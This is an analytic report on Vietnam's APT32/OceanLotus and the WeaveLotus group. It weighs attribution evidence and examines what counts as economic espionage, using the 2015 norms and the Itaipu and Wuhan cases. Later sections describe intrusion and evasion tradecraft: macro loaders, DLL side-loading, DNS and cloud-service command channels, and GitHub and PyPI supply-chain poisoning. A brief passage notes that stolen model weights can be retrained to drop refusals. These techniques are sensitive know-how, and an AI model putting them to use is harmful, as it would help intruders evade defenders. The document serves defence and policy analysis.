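# Economic espionage by Vietnam's APT32 and other regional state hacking groups

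## Who APT32 is and how a hacking group is tied to a state

APT32, also called OceanLotus, is a hacking group based in Vietnam. It breaks into computers to spy on their users, and researchers widely believe it serves the Vietnamese state. The Slovak security firm ESET traces its activity back to 2012, and possibly earlier, in its profile *OceanLotus* (2026). Carlyle Thayer's *Vietnam and Cyber Security* (2021) lists three kinds of target: Vietnamese dissidents, activists and journalists at home and abroad; the governments of Cambodia, China and Laos, along with the regional bloc ASEAN; and businesses, including the carmakers BMW, Hyundai and Toyota.

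The group drew little public notice for years, then became more widely known between 2017 and 2020. Its first known attack, according to Amnesty International's *Click and Bait* (2021), came in 2014 and targeted the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a US digital-rights organisation), the Associated Press and two Vietnamese activists. In May 2017 the US security firm FireEye described intrusions into foreign companies with business in Vietnam. Later that year another US firm, Volexity, reported that the group had tampered with more than 100 websites to watch their visitors. The group broke into BMW and Hyundai in 2019, then sent emails to Chinese officials during the first months of the coronavirus outbreak. In December 2020 Facebook publicly tied it to a Vietnamese company.

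After that, fewer public reports appeared, but the hacking evidently continued. Huntress' *Advanced Persistent Threat Targeting Vietnamese Human Rights Defenders* describes an intrusion, made public in 2024, that the firm suspects had lasted at least four years.

APT32 is usually described as a state-linked group, meaning hackers who work for a government, are under contract to it, or evidently serve its aims. Most of the uncertainty about APT32 is over which of these relationships applies. State backing matters to a company deciding how much to spend on defence, because a government can pay a team for years, has uses for secrets that no criminal could sell, and is unlikely to arrest its own hackers.

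### How intruders get in

Phishing means sending deceptive messages that get the reader to open a file, follow a link or hand over a password. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person or office. In April 2020, for example, APT32 emailed VOICE, a group in Manila that helps Vietnamese refugees, offering "some reviews" of the organisation and its work. APT32's emails of this kind carried spyware that, once opened, displayed a harmless document matching the message, so that the victim noticed nothing odd.

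Phishing usually delivers a backdoor, hidden software that lets an intruder return to a computer and control it. The backdoor gets instructions by contacting a command server, a machine on the internet that the hackers control. Investigators can later use both the backdoor and the server as evidence.

Hackers can also reach targets without email, by tampering with a website the targets already visit (a watering-hole attack) or with software or a service they trust (a supply-chain attack). ESET found that between October 2025 and March 2026 APT32 misused the update server of FireAnt Metakit, a program popular with Vietnamese stock investors, to deliver a backdoor, which only a few of the program's users received. The group may also target software developers. According to a May 2026 item on *OceanLotus*, a page about the group on the Taiwanese news site iThome, the Russian security firm Kaspersky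 suspects it of planting malware in packages on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python code.

Hackers can often break in without a zero-day, a software flaw that someone exploits before its maker has a fix. Zero-days are scarce and expensive, so people often treat them as a gauge of an attacker's strength. The bait documents that FireEye collected in 2017 instead used a fake error message to get readers to switch on macros, small programs inside an Office file. Switching them on let the intruders in.

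### Why one group has so many names

FireEye named the group APT32, where APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a capable group that keeps attacking its targets. The Chinese company Qihoo 360 had already named it OceanLotus in May 2015. Microsoft calls it Canvas Cyclone, CrowdStrike calls it Ocean Buffalo, and it is also known as APT-C-00.

Security firms use different names for what may be the same group mainly because each firm sees mostly its own customers' machines. It groups the intrusions it finds there by their shared tools and habits, then names the resulting cluster. A new name avoids assuming that the cluster contains the same people as another firm's. Marketing may also play some part.

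In early 2017, FireEye was tracking four clusters of activity that it believed were unrelated. After several weeks of work, it found enough technical evidence to link twelve past intrusions and merged the four clusters into APT32. The name therefore reflects a judgement about which intrusions belong together, and later evidence could expand the group or split it. This also explains why sources give different starting dates. ESET reports activity in 2012, FireEye dates the targeting of dissidents to at least 2013, and Amnesty International's account begins in 2014.

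### What the evidence shows

Attribution is the judgement, with a stated confidence, of who carried out an intrusion. In practice it means judging both that the same people carried out several intrusions and that they answer to a particular person or organisation. Excellent evidence for the first judgement can be worthless for the second. The evidence on APT32 ranges roughly from clues about motive, which are the weakest, to a named company.

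APT32's targets match the interests of the Vietnamese state. In the Committee to Protect Journalists' interview *How Vietnam-based hacking operation OceanLotus targets journalists* (2021), Volexity's president, Steven Adair, says that about 90 of the 120 sites in the group's 2017 campaign belonged to media and human rights organisations, and that nobody maintains an operation of that size in their spare time. Few people other than the Vietnamese authorities would pay to read the email of exiled Vietnamese bloggers.

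Doan (2025), in *Analyzing OceanLotus (APT32)*, makes a fuller case that the group is state-sponsored, arguing that it targets dissidents whom the government also jails, runs large and technically skilled campaigns, and spies on foreign officials. The point about skill seems the weakest, since criminals can be skilled too. The point about officials has a gap, which Doan partly concedes. It relies mainly on a leaked transcript of a call between presidents Duterte and Trump, but the call was mostly about Korean nuclear tests, which does little to explain why Vietnam would want the transcript.

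Inferring state backing from the group's targets is still reasonable, because the full range of victims is hard to explain without some government involvement. But the targets can't show whether the hackers were following orders, working under contract, or volunteering. The inference is strong for dissidents but weakest for companies such as BMW. FireEye wrote that the motives for the corporate intrusions varied and were in some cases unknown, and a reporter on the German investigation of the group said that the targeting of carmakers had surprised everybody.

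**Shared code and infrastructure.** This evidence is much firmer, but it ties intrusions to a group rather than to a state. FireEye listed nine intrusions at private-sector organisations between 2014 and 2016, with targets ranging from a German manufacturer to a Vietnamese bank, and all nine involved the same backdoor, WINDSHIELD. Amnesty International likewise tied the emails sent to activists to APT32 through a program called Kerrdown. Amnesty says only this group uses Kerrdown, which makes it good evidence of who was responsible. Kerrdown then fetched Cobalt Strike, a commercial kit for testing a company's defences, which is almost no help in identifying the attacker because pirated copies circulate widely.

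Infrastructure can also link attacks. Henderson, Roncone and colleagues (2020), in *Vietnamese Threat Actors APT32 Targeting Wuhan Government*, traced phishing emails sent to Chinese officials. A domain in the emails' tracking links had served as a command server the previous December in a campaign that probably targeted Southeast Asia.

This reasoning is partly circular, because if a firm uses a backdoor to decide which intrusions belong to a group, that backdoor will turn up throughout the group's record. Code can also leak, and domains can change hands. Overlapping techniques, like those Huntress cites, are even weaker evidence because anyone who reads the published reports can copy them. Even a perfect match only links one intrusion to another and doesn't show who the hackers work for.

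**Language and working hours.** Notes that programmers leave in their code, and the hours at which intruders type commands, can point to a country. The language of a bait document is a less reliable clue, because a competent spy writes in the victim's language. FireEye collected APT32 bait documents in Vietnamese, Chinese and English, but based its case on other evidence, mainly its investigations of the break-ins and the choice of victims. WeaveLotus, a newer group, is a better test of code comments and working hours as evidence because its link to Vietnam depends on them.

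Facebook's finding goes furthest because it names a company. *Taking Action Against Hackers in Bangladesh and Vietnam* (Gleicher and Dvilyanski, 2020) announced that Facebook had removed APT32's accounts and linked the activity to CyberOne Group, a Vietnamese IT company also known as CyberOne Security, CyberOne Technologies, Hành Tinh Company Limited, Planet and Diacauso.

Nathaniel Gleicher, who ran Facebook's security policy, told Reuters that technical evidence connected CyberOne's Facebook page with accounts in the hacking campaign and with other APT32 attacks (Stubbs and Pearson, 2020, *Facebook tracks 'OceanLotus' hackers to IT firm in Vietnam*). The evidence included online infrastructure, malicious code and techniques. Gleicher declined to give details because they would help the hackers hide.

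That is a respectable reason, but outsiders can check only half of the finding. Facebook published two file fingerprints and eight domains so that other firms could test whether the malware was APT32's, and analysts at FireEye and ESET told Reuters that the activity matched the group's. Their analysis supports the attribution to APT32, but the link to CyberOne still depends on Facebook's word. Two months later, Amnesty International could not independently verify a connection between the group and the company.

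The person running CyberOne's suspended Facebook page called the finding a mistake and wrote, "We are NOT Ocean Lotus." The company's careers page, which had advertised for people with hacking skills and experience of analysing malware, disappeared shortly after Reuters got in touch. That looks suspicious, but legitimate security firms hire people with the same skills.

### Run by, contracted by or aligned with

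Facebook told Reuters that it lacked the evidence to attribute APT32 to anyone beyond CyberOne. ESET now describes CyberOne as "believed to be used as a front", which is a stronger claim because it implies that someone else is behind the company. Small differences in wording like this cause much of the confusion about APT32.

The most cautious wording is that the group is "aligned with" the state, meaning that its work serves the state's aims, whether or not anyone in government gives the orders. FireEye used this wording in 2017, and ESET qualifies it further as "allegedly aligned". The group's long record of victims supports the claim of alignment well.

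"Contracted by" means that a government pays a private business to do the hacking. If Facebook is right about CyberOne, a contract is an obvious explanation, but Facebook published no evidence of a payment, agreement or instruction. Adair is sure the group operates out of Vietnam but declines to say whether it is an agency, a contractor or something else.

"Run by" means that the hackers are officials or soldiers. *Suspected Vietnamese cyber-spies targeting dissidents in Germany* (Leyden, 2020) reports that the US firm CrowdStrike considers APT32 a unit of the Vietnamese military called Command86. The article doesn't give CrowdStrike's evidence, so the claim is hard to assess. It could still be consistent with Facebook's finding, because a military unit could use a company as cover or work alongside one. On the published evidence, "aligned with" is well founded, "contracted by" is plausible,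 and "run by" depends on one firm's reported opinion.

Vietnam's foreign ministry has denied any connection to APT32's attacks, and in 2020 it called the reports about Chinese officials unfounded. The Vietnamese embassy in Berlin did not reply when the Committee to Protect Journalists asked for comment. Such denials carry little information, since a government would issue them whether or not it was guilty. Doan points out that North Korea kept denying the 2014 attack on Sony after the FBI had formally blamed it.

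A formal accusation by another government would add weight, because governments can draw on intercepted communications and informants as well as malware. The accusers here are mostly private: FireEye, Volexity, ESET, Facebook, and the journalists and rights groups who worked with similar material. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank that keeps a public tracker of state-backed hacking, lists Vietnam only as APT32's "suspected" sponsor and the reaction of the victims' governments as "unknown". *Targeting of Vietnamese dissidents, human rights workers, journalists, and private companies* (2020), the tracker's entry on the German cases, including BMW, also lists the reaction as "unknown". The tracker therefore provides no official finding, though "unknown" doesn't rule out charges, sanctions or a quiet protest.

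The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), by contrast, is a formal attribution that carries the names of ten agencies from seven countries. It calls the hackers Chinese government-linked and identifies a company, Integrity Technology Group, as having enabled them. This is similar to Facebook's allegation about CyberOne, but it has the authority of governments behind it.

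### WeaveLotus, a hard case

On 26 November 2026 the security firm SOCRadar described a previously unreported group, which it named WeaveLotus. In August and September the group had broken into five government, military and legislative bodies in Thailand and the Philippines. It had also scanned more than 30 Indonesian agencies without breaking in.

The hackers used simple methods, according to ThreatRoundup's *WeaveLotus Used Default Passwords to Raid Thai and Philippine Agencies* (2026). Their ways in included a factory-set password that nobody had changed and a known flaw that a US government agency had listed as under attack since July 2024. They still took 19 gigabytes of documents from a Thai legislative body and 349,782 records on national strategy and budgets.

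SOCRadar linked the group to Vietnam through several clues, according to The Hacker News' *Suspected Vietnam-Linked Hackers Target Southeast Asia in South China Sea Espionage Campaign* (2026). The code contained comments in native Vietnamese, and the operators worked hours that fit the UTC+7 time zone. They also ran automated searches for news of military agreements involving the Philippines, China and the United States, with an emphasis on the South China Sea, where Vietnam has territorial claims.

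None of these clues is convincing alone. Thailand, Cambodia, Laos and western Indonesia share Vietnam's time zone, and an intruder anywhere might choose to work during office hours there. A careful impostor could plant Vietnamese comments. Several governments want to know about military deals in the South China Sea. The clues are stronger together because the comments make a Thai or Indonesian team less likely, and the hours make a Vietnamese speaker in California less likely. They tentatively place the hackers in Vietnam but don't show who pays them.

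SOCRadar has moderate confidence in the tie to Vietnam, which in analysts' usage means the evidence is credible but leaves room for another explanation. It also says the evidence does not settle whether the state sponsors the group. The Hacker News opened its story by calling the group "Vietnam-sponsored", without that qualification. Readers who learn of an attribution second-hand will often see it stated with more certainty than in the original analysis.

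SOCRadar links WeaveLotus to APT32 with only low confidence, because WeaveLotus sent no spear-phishing emails, used none of APT32's malware, and did not run its command servers through cloud services. In 2020 the German reporter Hakan Tanriverdi told Leyden that he didn't think Vietnam had other groups of this type. If he were right, evidence that a hacker was Vietnamese would nearly amount to evidence of APT32. WeaveLotus makes that inference unsafe, because it may be a separate Vietnamese group. Its known victims were also all public bodies, so even a firm link to the Vietnamese state would not be evidence of spying on companies.

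### Model weights

Unlike these victims, an AI company holds model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Producing them takes enormous amounts of computing and skilled work, but they can be copied with a file transfer. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, which is roughly fifty times what WeaveLotus took from the Thai legislative body but still fits on a single disk. A stolen car design isn't worth much until the thief builds a factory, whereas stolen weights give the thief most of the product once he has suitable computers and the software to run the model. The company also loses control over how the model is used. When it serves the model over the internet, it can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's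 machines, nor can it cancel that copy as it could a stolen password, and the new owner can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

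## What counts as economic espionage

Economic espionage usually means a state secretly taking business information to give its own companies or industries an advantage. A government that copied an AI company's weights might give them to a domestic competitor, use them in its military, or study them to learn what its rivals can do. All three would be spying, but only the first clearly fits this definition. Investigators can often find out what an intruder copied and, despite the problems with attribution, may be able to link the intrusion to a state. Most of the difficult cases depend on the state's purpose, which is much harder to establish.

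Some writers define economic espionage more broadly. *State-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial purposes on the rise*, published in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), includes campaigns that a state merely condones. Under that definition, hackers who rob foreign companies on their own account would count if their government knew and did not stop them.

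### The American statute

The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes. Section 1831 covers stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government, and section 1832 covers ordinary trade secret theft. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

Prosecutors have four things to prove under section 1831, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *1124. Elements of the Offense Under 18 U.S.C. § 1831*, an archived entry in its manual for prosecutors:

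1. The defendant stole the information, or obtained, destroyed or passed it on without the owner's permission.
2. The defendant knew that it was proprietary.
3. It was in fact a trade secret.
4. The defendant knew or intended that the crime would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *1128. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four* defines an "instrumentality" to include any business that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. A state-owned carmaker would easily qualify, but a private one would need evidence of state sponsorship.

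Despite the statute's name, the benefit to the foreign government need not be economic. A strategic or tactical gain is enough, so someone who steals a radar design for a foreign navy commits economic espionage under American law even if no company profits. Section 1832 has no foreign element, but the thief must intend someone other than the owner to profit, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *1133. 18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four* explains. The thief must also know that the theft will injure the owner. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* contrasts this requirement with section 1831, where the intended foreign benefit is enough.

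The Ninth Circuit's model instruction, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, requires the jury to find that foreign benefit beyond a reasonable doubt. If prosecutors can prove the theft but not the foreign link, they can use section 1832 instead. Copying a file may therefore be either crime, depending on what the person knew or intended.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the American statute covers theft abroad only if the offender is a US national or an act that furthered the crime took place in the United States. A Vietnamese intrusion into a German carmaker could therefore fall outside it. The statute is still useful as a definition of economic espionage, but it doesn't determine what states may do to one another.

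### The promises of 2015

Governments mostly accept that other governments will spy on them. The United States accepted spying for national security but wanted an exception for spying for commercial gain, which it considered unacceptable, according to Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*. In 2014 it charged Chinese military officers with hacking and economic espionage, and by August 2015 it was reportedly preparing sanctions.

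The following month Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft by hacking of intellectual property, including trade secrets and other confidential business information, with "the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial ...". In November the leaders of the G20 (2015), meeting in Antalya, adopted nearly the same words and applied them to every country. They also called on states to respect privacy online, but did not ban spying on governments.

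Under both texts, whether a theft breaks the promise depends almost entirely on its intent. A state that steals an engine design for its aircraft industry breaks both promises, but it breaks neither if it steals the design for its air force. Burke points out that Obama and Xi never said where the line between these purposes ran, and that many new technologies have both civilian and military uses. A Chinese official could sincerely regard the theft of such a technology, for example AI model weights, as a matter of national security.

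The leaders of India, South Korea and Turkey made the Antalya promise as members of the G20. Its wording also covers Vietnam, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, but their leaders never made the promise because those countries are not members.

The promises may not have changed much, even at first. The Cipher Brief counts more than 60 active Chinese economic espionage operations in 2013 and just over 30 by early 2015, months before the summit. The number later fell to a handful, but most of the decline came before the deal. The Washington Times (2018) reported that in November 2018 Rob Joyce, an official at the US National Security Agency, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. Yet The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* finds fairly limited evidence of Chinese intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement's terms. Joyce may have seen secret evidence, but the wording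 of the agreement could also explain the disagreement by itself, since an official can know exactly what China took and still be unable to show that a company was meant to profit.

In *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes*, published in February 2025, Priyandita and Hogeveen conclude that states had not kept their 2015 promise, and estimate that such theft grew fourfold between 2015 and 2023. Indonesia, India and Brazil each chaired the G20 during those years or just after, but none put the subject on the agenda. Russia, another G20 member, has a public law that directs its intelligence agencies to promote the country's economic development, according to *The threat of state-sponsored industrial espionage*, a paper from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS). The FBI's joint advisory shows that accusations of Chinese hacking continued into 2026,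 though an accusation of hacking does not necessarily allege commercial theft.

The fourfold figure deserves some caution because the US State Department, which has an interest in the norm, paid for the study, and because public reporting of intrusions also grew over the period. Counts in this field tend to record who the victim was, because that is what the public record contains. ASPI's map of operations against private entities, in The Strategist's *Combating the cyber heists that are costing the global economy*, draws on the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker, and a company can appear on such a map whatever the hackers wanted from it. Cost estimates have a similar problem. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *The cost of espionage* gives a minimum of 12.5 billion Australian dollars for 2023–24, but that total combines state hacking, insiders, stolen intellectual property and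 the money spent on defence.

### Five reasons to enter a company's network

Passing secrets to domestic firms is the central case of economic espionage, but a state could have at least four other reasons for breaking into a company. It may want an edge in a negotiation, for instance over a tax break or the price of gas. It may want to police or pressure the company. It may mainly want information about the company's customers or contacts, since a phone operator or a hotel chain holds records on people who interest a security service. Or it may need money, as North Korea does when its hackers steal cryptocurrency.

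Hacking for policing, to reach contacts or to raise money falls outside the definition. Hacking to help in a negotiation is harder to classify, because it depends on who is negotiating for the state. The theft counts if a state oil company uses stolen papers to outbid a foreign rival, because a domestic firm has gained an advantage, but not if a finance ministry uses them to collect more tax.

Each purpose should leave somewhat different traces:

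| Purpose | Files taken and departments entered | Timing | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass secrets to domestic firms | Designs, test results and supplier prices, from research, engineering and purchasing | Tracks the plans of a domestic industry, perhaps for years | A competitor's product or bid that relies on the stolen details |
| Gain an edge in a negotiation | Price limits, legal advice and board papers, from executives and lawyers | Bunches before talks or a deadline | The other side seems to know the company's limit |
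| Police or pressure the company | Tax, permit and staff records, from finance and the local office | Surrounds an inspection, a dispute or a new law | A raid, fine or demand based on facts the company never disclosed |
| Reach customers or contacts | Customer databases, message logs and mailboxes, from support and IT | Follows political events, or the movements of a particular person | Arrests of customers, or phishing from the company's own accounts |
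| Raise money | Payment systems and saleable data, from the treasury | As soon as access allows | Transfers, a ransom note, or an advertisement for the data |

Financial motives are the easiest to recognise, because the intrusion usually ends with a theft or demand that is obvious to the victim. Other purposes are easy to confuse. Intruders tend to start with whoever opened the email, so the first department they enter reveals little about their purpose. Where they go next is more informative, but many companies never learn which files were taken, because they kept no logs or the intruder encrypted the files before sending them out. Timing can also mislead, because a large company always has some negotiation, inspection or product launch coming up, and almost any intrusion will happen shortly before one.

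A competitor's later use of stolen information is the best evidence of economic espionage, but also the scarcest. Such use may take years to appear, and a competitor can also learn a great deal by hiring engineers or taking a rival's product apart. The absence of such use does not rule out espionage, because a state can steal a design for a domestic firm that then cannot build it.

Suppose a group copies a foreign manufacturer's list of supplier prices. The government could give the list to a domestic manufacturer, which would be economic espionage. Its customs office could instead use the list to catch false import declarations, or a ministry could use it to bargain over a subsidy. The backdoor, the command server and the stolen file would be the same in each case. The cases differ in how officials decide to use the list. Investigators don't see that decision, which may come months after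 the theft, and the hackers may never learn of it. Officials may also use the list in more than one of these ways.

### The Wuhan emails

APT32's emails to Chinese officials in early 2020 are hard to classify as economic espionage because the victim was not a business. The first known email went to China's Ministry of Emergency Management on 6 January, six days after Wuhan's health authorities announced a cluster of pneumonia cases. Henderson and colleagues found that it contained a tracking link, which let the senders see whether the recipient had opened the email. They also found tracking links aimed at the Wuhan government, and malware that displayed a Chinese-titled document about the virus while it installed itself. They judged that the group wanted intelligence on COVID-19.

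That is probably right, but the judgement rests on the targets and timing, because the researchers reported no stolen files. The 6 January email had a subject line about bids for office equipment, and APT32 had spied on China's government before, so that email could have been routine spying. The later bait about the virus makes the pandemic explanation more convincing for the campaign as a whole.

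If the judgement is correct, this was not economic espionage. The hackers were probably looking for official information on how far the disease had spread, probably to help a government decide whether to close its border. Early warning of an epidemic is very valuable to an economy, but it doesn't favour one country's firms over another's. A theft of vaccine data from a Chinese drug company would have been harder to classify. The promises of 2015 would have covered it if Vietnam had wanted to give a Vietnamese manufacturer a lead, but not if it had wanted to protect its population.

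### The price of Itaipu's electricity

Brazil and Paraguay jointly run the Itaipu dam on their border, and each has a right to half of its electricity. Paraguay uses less than its half and has to sell the surplus to Brazil. Annex C of the dam's treaty, which sets the financial terms, came up for revision in 2023.

On 31 March 2025 the Brazilian news site UOL reported that Brazil's intelligence agency, ABIN, had hacked computers in Paraguay's Congress and presidency. According to The Brazilian Report, UOL relied on testimony that a former ABIN employee had given to the federal police. Correio Braziliense (2025) reported that the aim was apparently to help Brazil negotiate with Paraguay, which wanted to raise the price of the surplus. MercoPress (2025) adds that the hackers reportedly used Cobalt Strike, a commercial kit also found in APT32's attacks on activists, and worked through servers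 in Chile and Panama.

Brazil's foreign ministry confirmed that the previous government had authorised the operation in June 2022 and that ABIN's acting director had cancelled it on 27 March 2023, according to Revista Cenarium's *Lula Government denies involvement in hacker action against Paraguay*. Michigan Public's *Paraguay recalls ambassador to Brazil over espionage revelations* (2025) reports that the Brazilian government did not explain what the operation involved or whom it targeted. The operation's existence and dates are therefore well established, but accounts of the hacking methods and the victims depend on reported testimony.

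Paraguay recalled its ambassador and suspended the talks. In November 2025 Brazil handed over a confidential report and Paraguay declared the matter closed (Laboissière, 2025, *Brazil and Paraguay to resume talks on Itaipu dam in December*). A year later the two countries had still not revised Annex C, and a scandal that brought down Paraguay's president had stalled the talks again (Fantin, 2026, *Crise no Paraguai e Tratado de Itaipu*).

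The operation began the year before the annex came up for revision, which fits a negotiating purpose well. The evidence that Brazil used what it learned is much weaker. In 2024 the two governments agreed on a tariff of US$19.28 per kilowatt until 2026 (Brazil Reports, *Brazil, Paraguay resume Itaipu hydropower talks months after espionage operation fallout*, 2025). Brazil paid more than before but less than Paraguay had asked, and negotiations without spying would probably have ended in a similar compromise.

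This case is closer to economic espionage than the Wuhan emails are, because the subject was a price. It still seems to fall outside the definition, since the reported victims were public officials and the Brazilian state wanted better terms as a buyer. Cheap power could also help Brazilian industry, and Fantin reports that companies are moving to Paraguay for electricity at 30 to 40 dollars per megawatt-hour, against more than 80 in Brazil. But if every saving that reaches industry counted, nearly all spying on trade or energy talks would be economic espionage, and the governments that made the 2015 promises can hardly have meant to give that up. Paraguay's foreign minister complained of interference in his country's internal affairs, an objection that would apply to any spying.

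The alleged purpose became public because someone inside the agency talked. Paraguay's foreign minister had "no evidence" of an attack on the country's systems, The Independent reported, and its technology ministry had found no weakness in them. If its technicians had found Cobalt Strike and traced it to a server in Panama, they would have known about the break-in but still had to guess that the intruder was interested in electricity prices.

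## How APT32 breaks into companies

The security firm Cybereason published an unusually full account of an APT32 intrusion, *Operation Cobalt Kitty*, in May 2017, two years before the break-ins at BMW and Hyundai. The victim was a global corporation based in Asia. Its IT department suspected a breach but couldn't find the source, so it called in Cybereason, whose analysts found that the hackers had been in the network for at least a year. The hackers eventually controlled more than 40 PCs and servers.

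### One intrusion, from the first email to the theft

The hackers picked a group of employees with some care and emailed them links to malicious websites or Word documents containing macros. They targeted senior management, and they compromised the computers of vice presidents, senior directors and key staff in the operational departments.

A macro gives an intruder only brief access, because the user will soon close the document and shut down the computer. The macros therefore added two jobs to the Windows task scheduler, which runs programs at set times. These jobs downloaded more malware from the hackers' server. The malware, mostly Cobalt Strike, ran in the computer's memory through PowerShell, a scripting tool that Windows administrators use every day. This left little on the disk for antivirus software to scan, and the company's security products detected none of the malware.

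After Cybereason alerted the company to the break-in, the company blocked PowerShell. Within 48 hours the hackers had almost completely stopped using it and had brought in two backdoors that no security firm had described before. The analysts concluded that the hackers had prepared for discovery, which seems right, since writing and testing two stealthy backdoors would take more than two days.

Both backdoors relied on DLL side-loading. Windows programs keep some of their code in separate files, called DLLs, and some programs will load any file with the expected name. The hackers paired genuine programs from Microsoft, Google and Kaspersky with malicious DLLs, so that software the targeted company trusted ran the backdoor.

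The attackers then infected a string of new machines while the investigation was under way. They collected passwords with more than ten disguised versions of Mimikatz, a free tool that most antivirus products recognise, and used the stolen passwords to log in to other computers through Windows' own features. They eventually controlled a database server, file servers and the domain controller, which checks employees' logins across the company.

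After that they went quiet for four weeks, then returned with new tools for getting round the company's defences, including one that alerted them whenever someone changed a password. Resetting passwords, a standard way to lock intruders out, was nearly useless on any machine running that tool.

Cybereason (2017) said the hackers aimed to steal proprietary business information, which would fit economic espionage. But its published summary describes how data left the network without identifying the files taken, and the firm would tell SecurityWeek only that the target was "a global corporation in Asia". Outsiders who don't know the victim can't check whether a Vietnamese competitor later benefited. Cybereason also wrote that no public evidence confirmed that APT32 was a state group.

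Three years later the group had much the same habits. Microsoft's *Threat actor leverages coin miner techniques to stay under the radar* (2020) describes intrusions at companies and government bodies in France and Vietnam in July and August 2020. The hackers emailed only one person in each organisation, with subject lines such as "Draft Contract", and exchanged several emails with some recipients before they opened the attachment. In one network, the hackers spent a month exploring before they moved to a server.

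The hackers also installed cryptocurrency miners on the victims' machines. These earned just over $1,000 in total, a poor return for such a skilled team, and Microsoft considers them mainly a distraction. Security staff see miners constantly and give them low priority, so a company might delete the miner and never look for the spies. As in 2017, the hackers kept stealing passwords and infecting machines while the victims were trying to force them out.

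### How the group hides its traffic

A backdoor has to contact its command server, which gives defenders a chance to notice it. A company can block connections to addresses it doesn't recognise. APT32 usually disguises the traffic as something the company needs and can't easily block.

In Cobalt Kitty the backdoors put their messages inside DNS lookups, the requests computers make to find a website's address. They sent these lookups through public DNS servers run by Google and OpenDNS, which few organisations filter. The hackers also planted a macro in the company's copies of Microsoft Outlook, which let them send instructions and receive stolen data by email. The macro deleted the messages afterwards. Cybereason considered this technique very rare.

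The group takes the same approach with its other tools. According to WeLiveSecurity, the research site of the security firm ESET, a backdoor called PHOREAL uses ICMP messages, which computers normally send to check whether another machine is reachable. More recently the group has used ordinary office services. The malware in its GitHub campaign took instructions through Notion, a note-taking service, and the malware suspected to be APT32's on PyPI used Zulip, a team chat program. This way the hackers don't have to run a server that investigators could find and block, but the service can close their account, as Zulip did.

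### What SPECTRALVIPER adds

APT32's current main backdoor is SPECTRALVIPER. Elastic Security Labs first described it in June 2023 in *Elastic charms SPECTRALVIPER*, after finding it at a large Vietnamese agribusiness. The firm then found it at a Vietnamese financial company that it already knew the hackers had entered. Elastic attributed the campaign with moderate confidence to hackers affiliated with the Vietnamese state, whom it considered the same as APT32.

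Most of what SPECTRALVIPER does is standard for a backdoor. It copies and deletes files, borrows the permissions of other users and runs further programs inside legitimate ones. Its more interesting feature is that the hackers can make one infected machine an orchestrator, which communicates with the command server and relays instructions to the other infected machines over the company's internal network. If the 40 machines in Cobalt Kitty had worked this way, someone watching the company's internet connection might have seen only one of them behaving oddly.

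The traffic that does leave the network looks like encrypted web browsing. The backdoor hides its description of the infected computer in a cookie, a small piece of data that browsers routinely send to websites. The hackers also choose command server names to suit each victim, so an investor's computer appears to be visiting a site about finance. Each measure makes an analyst slightly less likely to investigate the traffic, though none is a breakthrough.

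The design also has weak points. Elastic Security Labs found that the internal channel had no access control, so another intruder or a defender could in principle take it over, but they would first have to work out its encrypted protocol. The backdoor also encrypts its own text with a key that counts up from zero.

WeLiveSecurity reports that APT32 used SPECTRALVIPER to stay inside a Vietnamese infrastructure and transport construction company for well over a year. The article gives the start as mid-2024 in one place and November 2024 in another, and the end as January or February 2026. The researchers didn't see how the hackers got in, but suspect a flaw in a database server that was open to the internet. They found several variants of SPECTRALVIPER on the network, possibly adapted to individual machines.

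APT32 was probably off the grid for less time than The Hacker News (2026) reports. It writes that the group disappeared for nearly three years after Facebook exposed CyberOne in 2020, until SPECTRALVIPER appeared. But the Chinese security firm QiAnXin dates a new wave of attacks under the OceanLotus name to mid-2022, and in February of that year the hackers had registered one of the servers that Elastic Security Labs found.

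### Software that developers trust

Phishing works on one person at a time, and companies have spent years training staff to distrust email. They have done much less to make programmers wary of code libraries, or anyone wary of software updates. Since at least 2024, APT32 has been moving toward attacks through these libraries and updates.

In January 2025 the Chinese security firm ThreatBook reported that APT32 had planted malware on GitHub, where programmers share code. According to GBHackers' *APT32 Turns GitHub into a Weapon Against Security Teams and Enterprise Networks*, the hackers posed as a security researcher at a well-known Chinese financial technology company. They copied several legitimate tools to their account to make the account look real, then published their own tools, with plug-ins for Cobalt Strike.

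The attackers put the malicious code in a settings file for Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming tool. It ran when the researcher compiled the project, then deleted itself. They targeted Chinese security researchers and large technology companies. The researchers were well-chosen targets because they have privileged access to their employers' networks and download hacking tools for work.

The hackers later deleted the projects, but other researchers had already copied the code into their own, according to GBHackers, and Chinese blogs had recommended it. This shows that the code spread but doesn't establish that the hackers stole anything, and the public reports name no victim company. The reported dates also don't quite match, since Securitricks' *APT32 Poisoning GitHub, Targeting Chinese Cybersecurity Professionals and Specific Large Enterprises* (2025) places the attack between mid-September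 and early October 2024, while the GitHub account dates from 10 October. The attribution relies on similarities to earlier APT32 attacks, according to Doan's University of Washington paper.

In July 2025 someone uploaded three Python packages to PyPI that imitated popular libraries. Kaspersky's *OceanLotus suspected of using PyPI to deliver ZiChatBot malware* (May 2026) explains that two of them contained malware for Windows and Linux. The third was clean, but it listed one of the malicious packages as a dependency (code it needs to run). Installing the clean package therefore installed the malicious one too, and a reviewer who read only the clean package would find nothing wrong. The malware then waited for instructions in a Zulip chat and posted a heart emoji after carrying one out.

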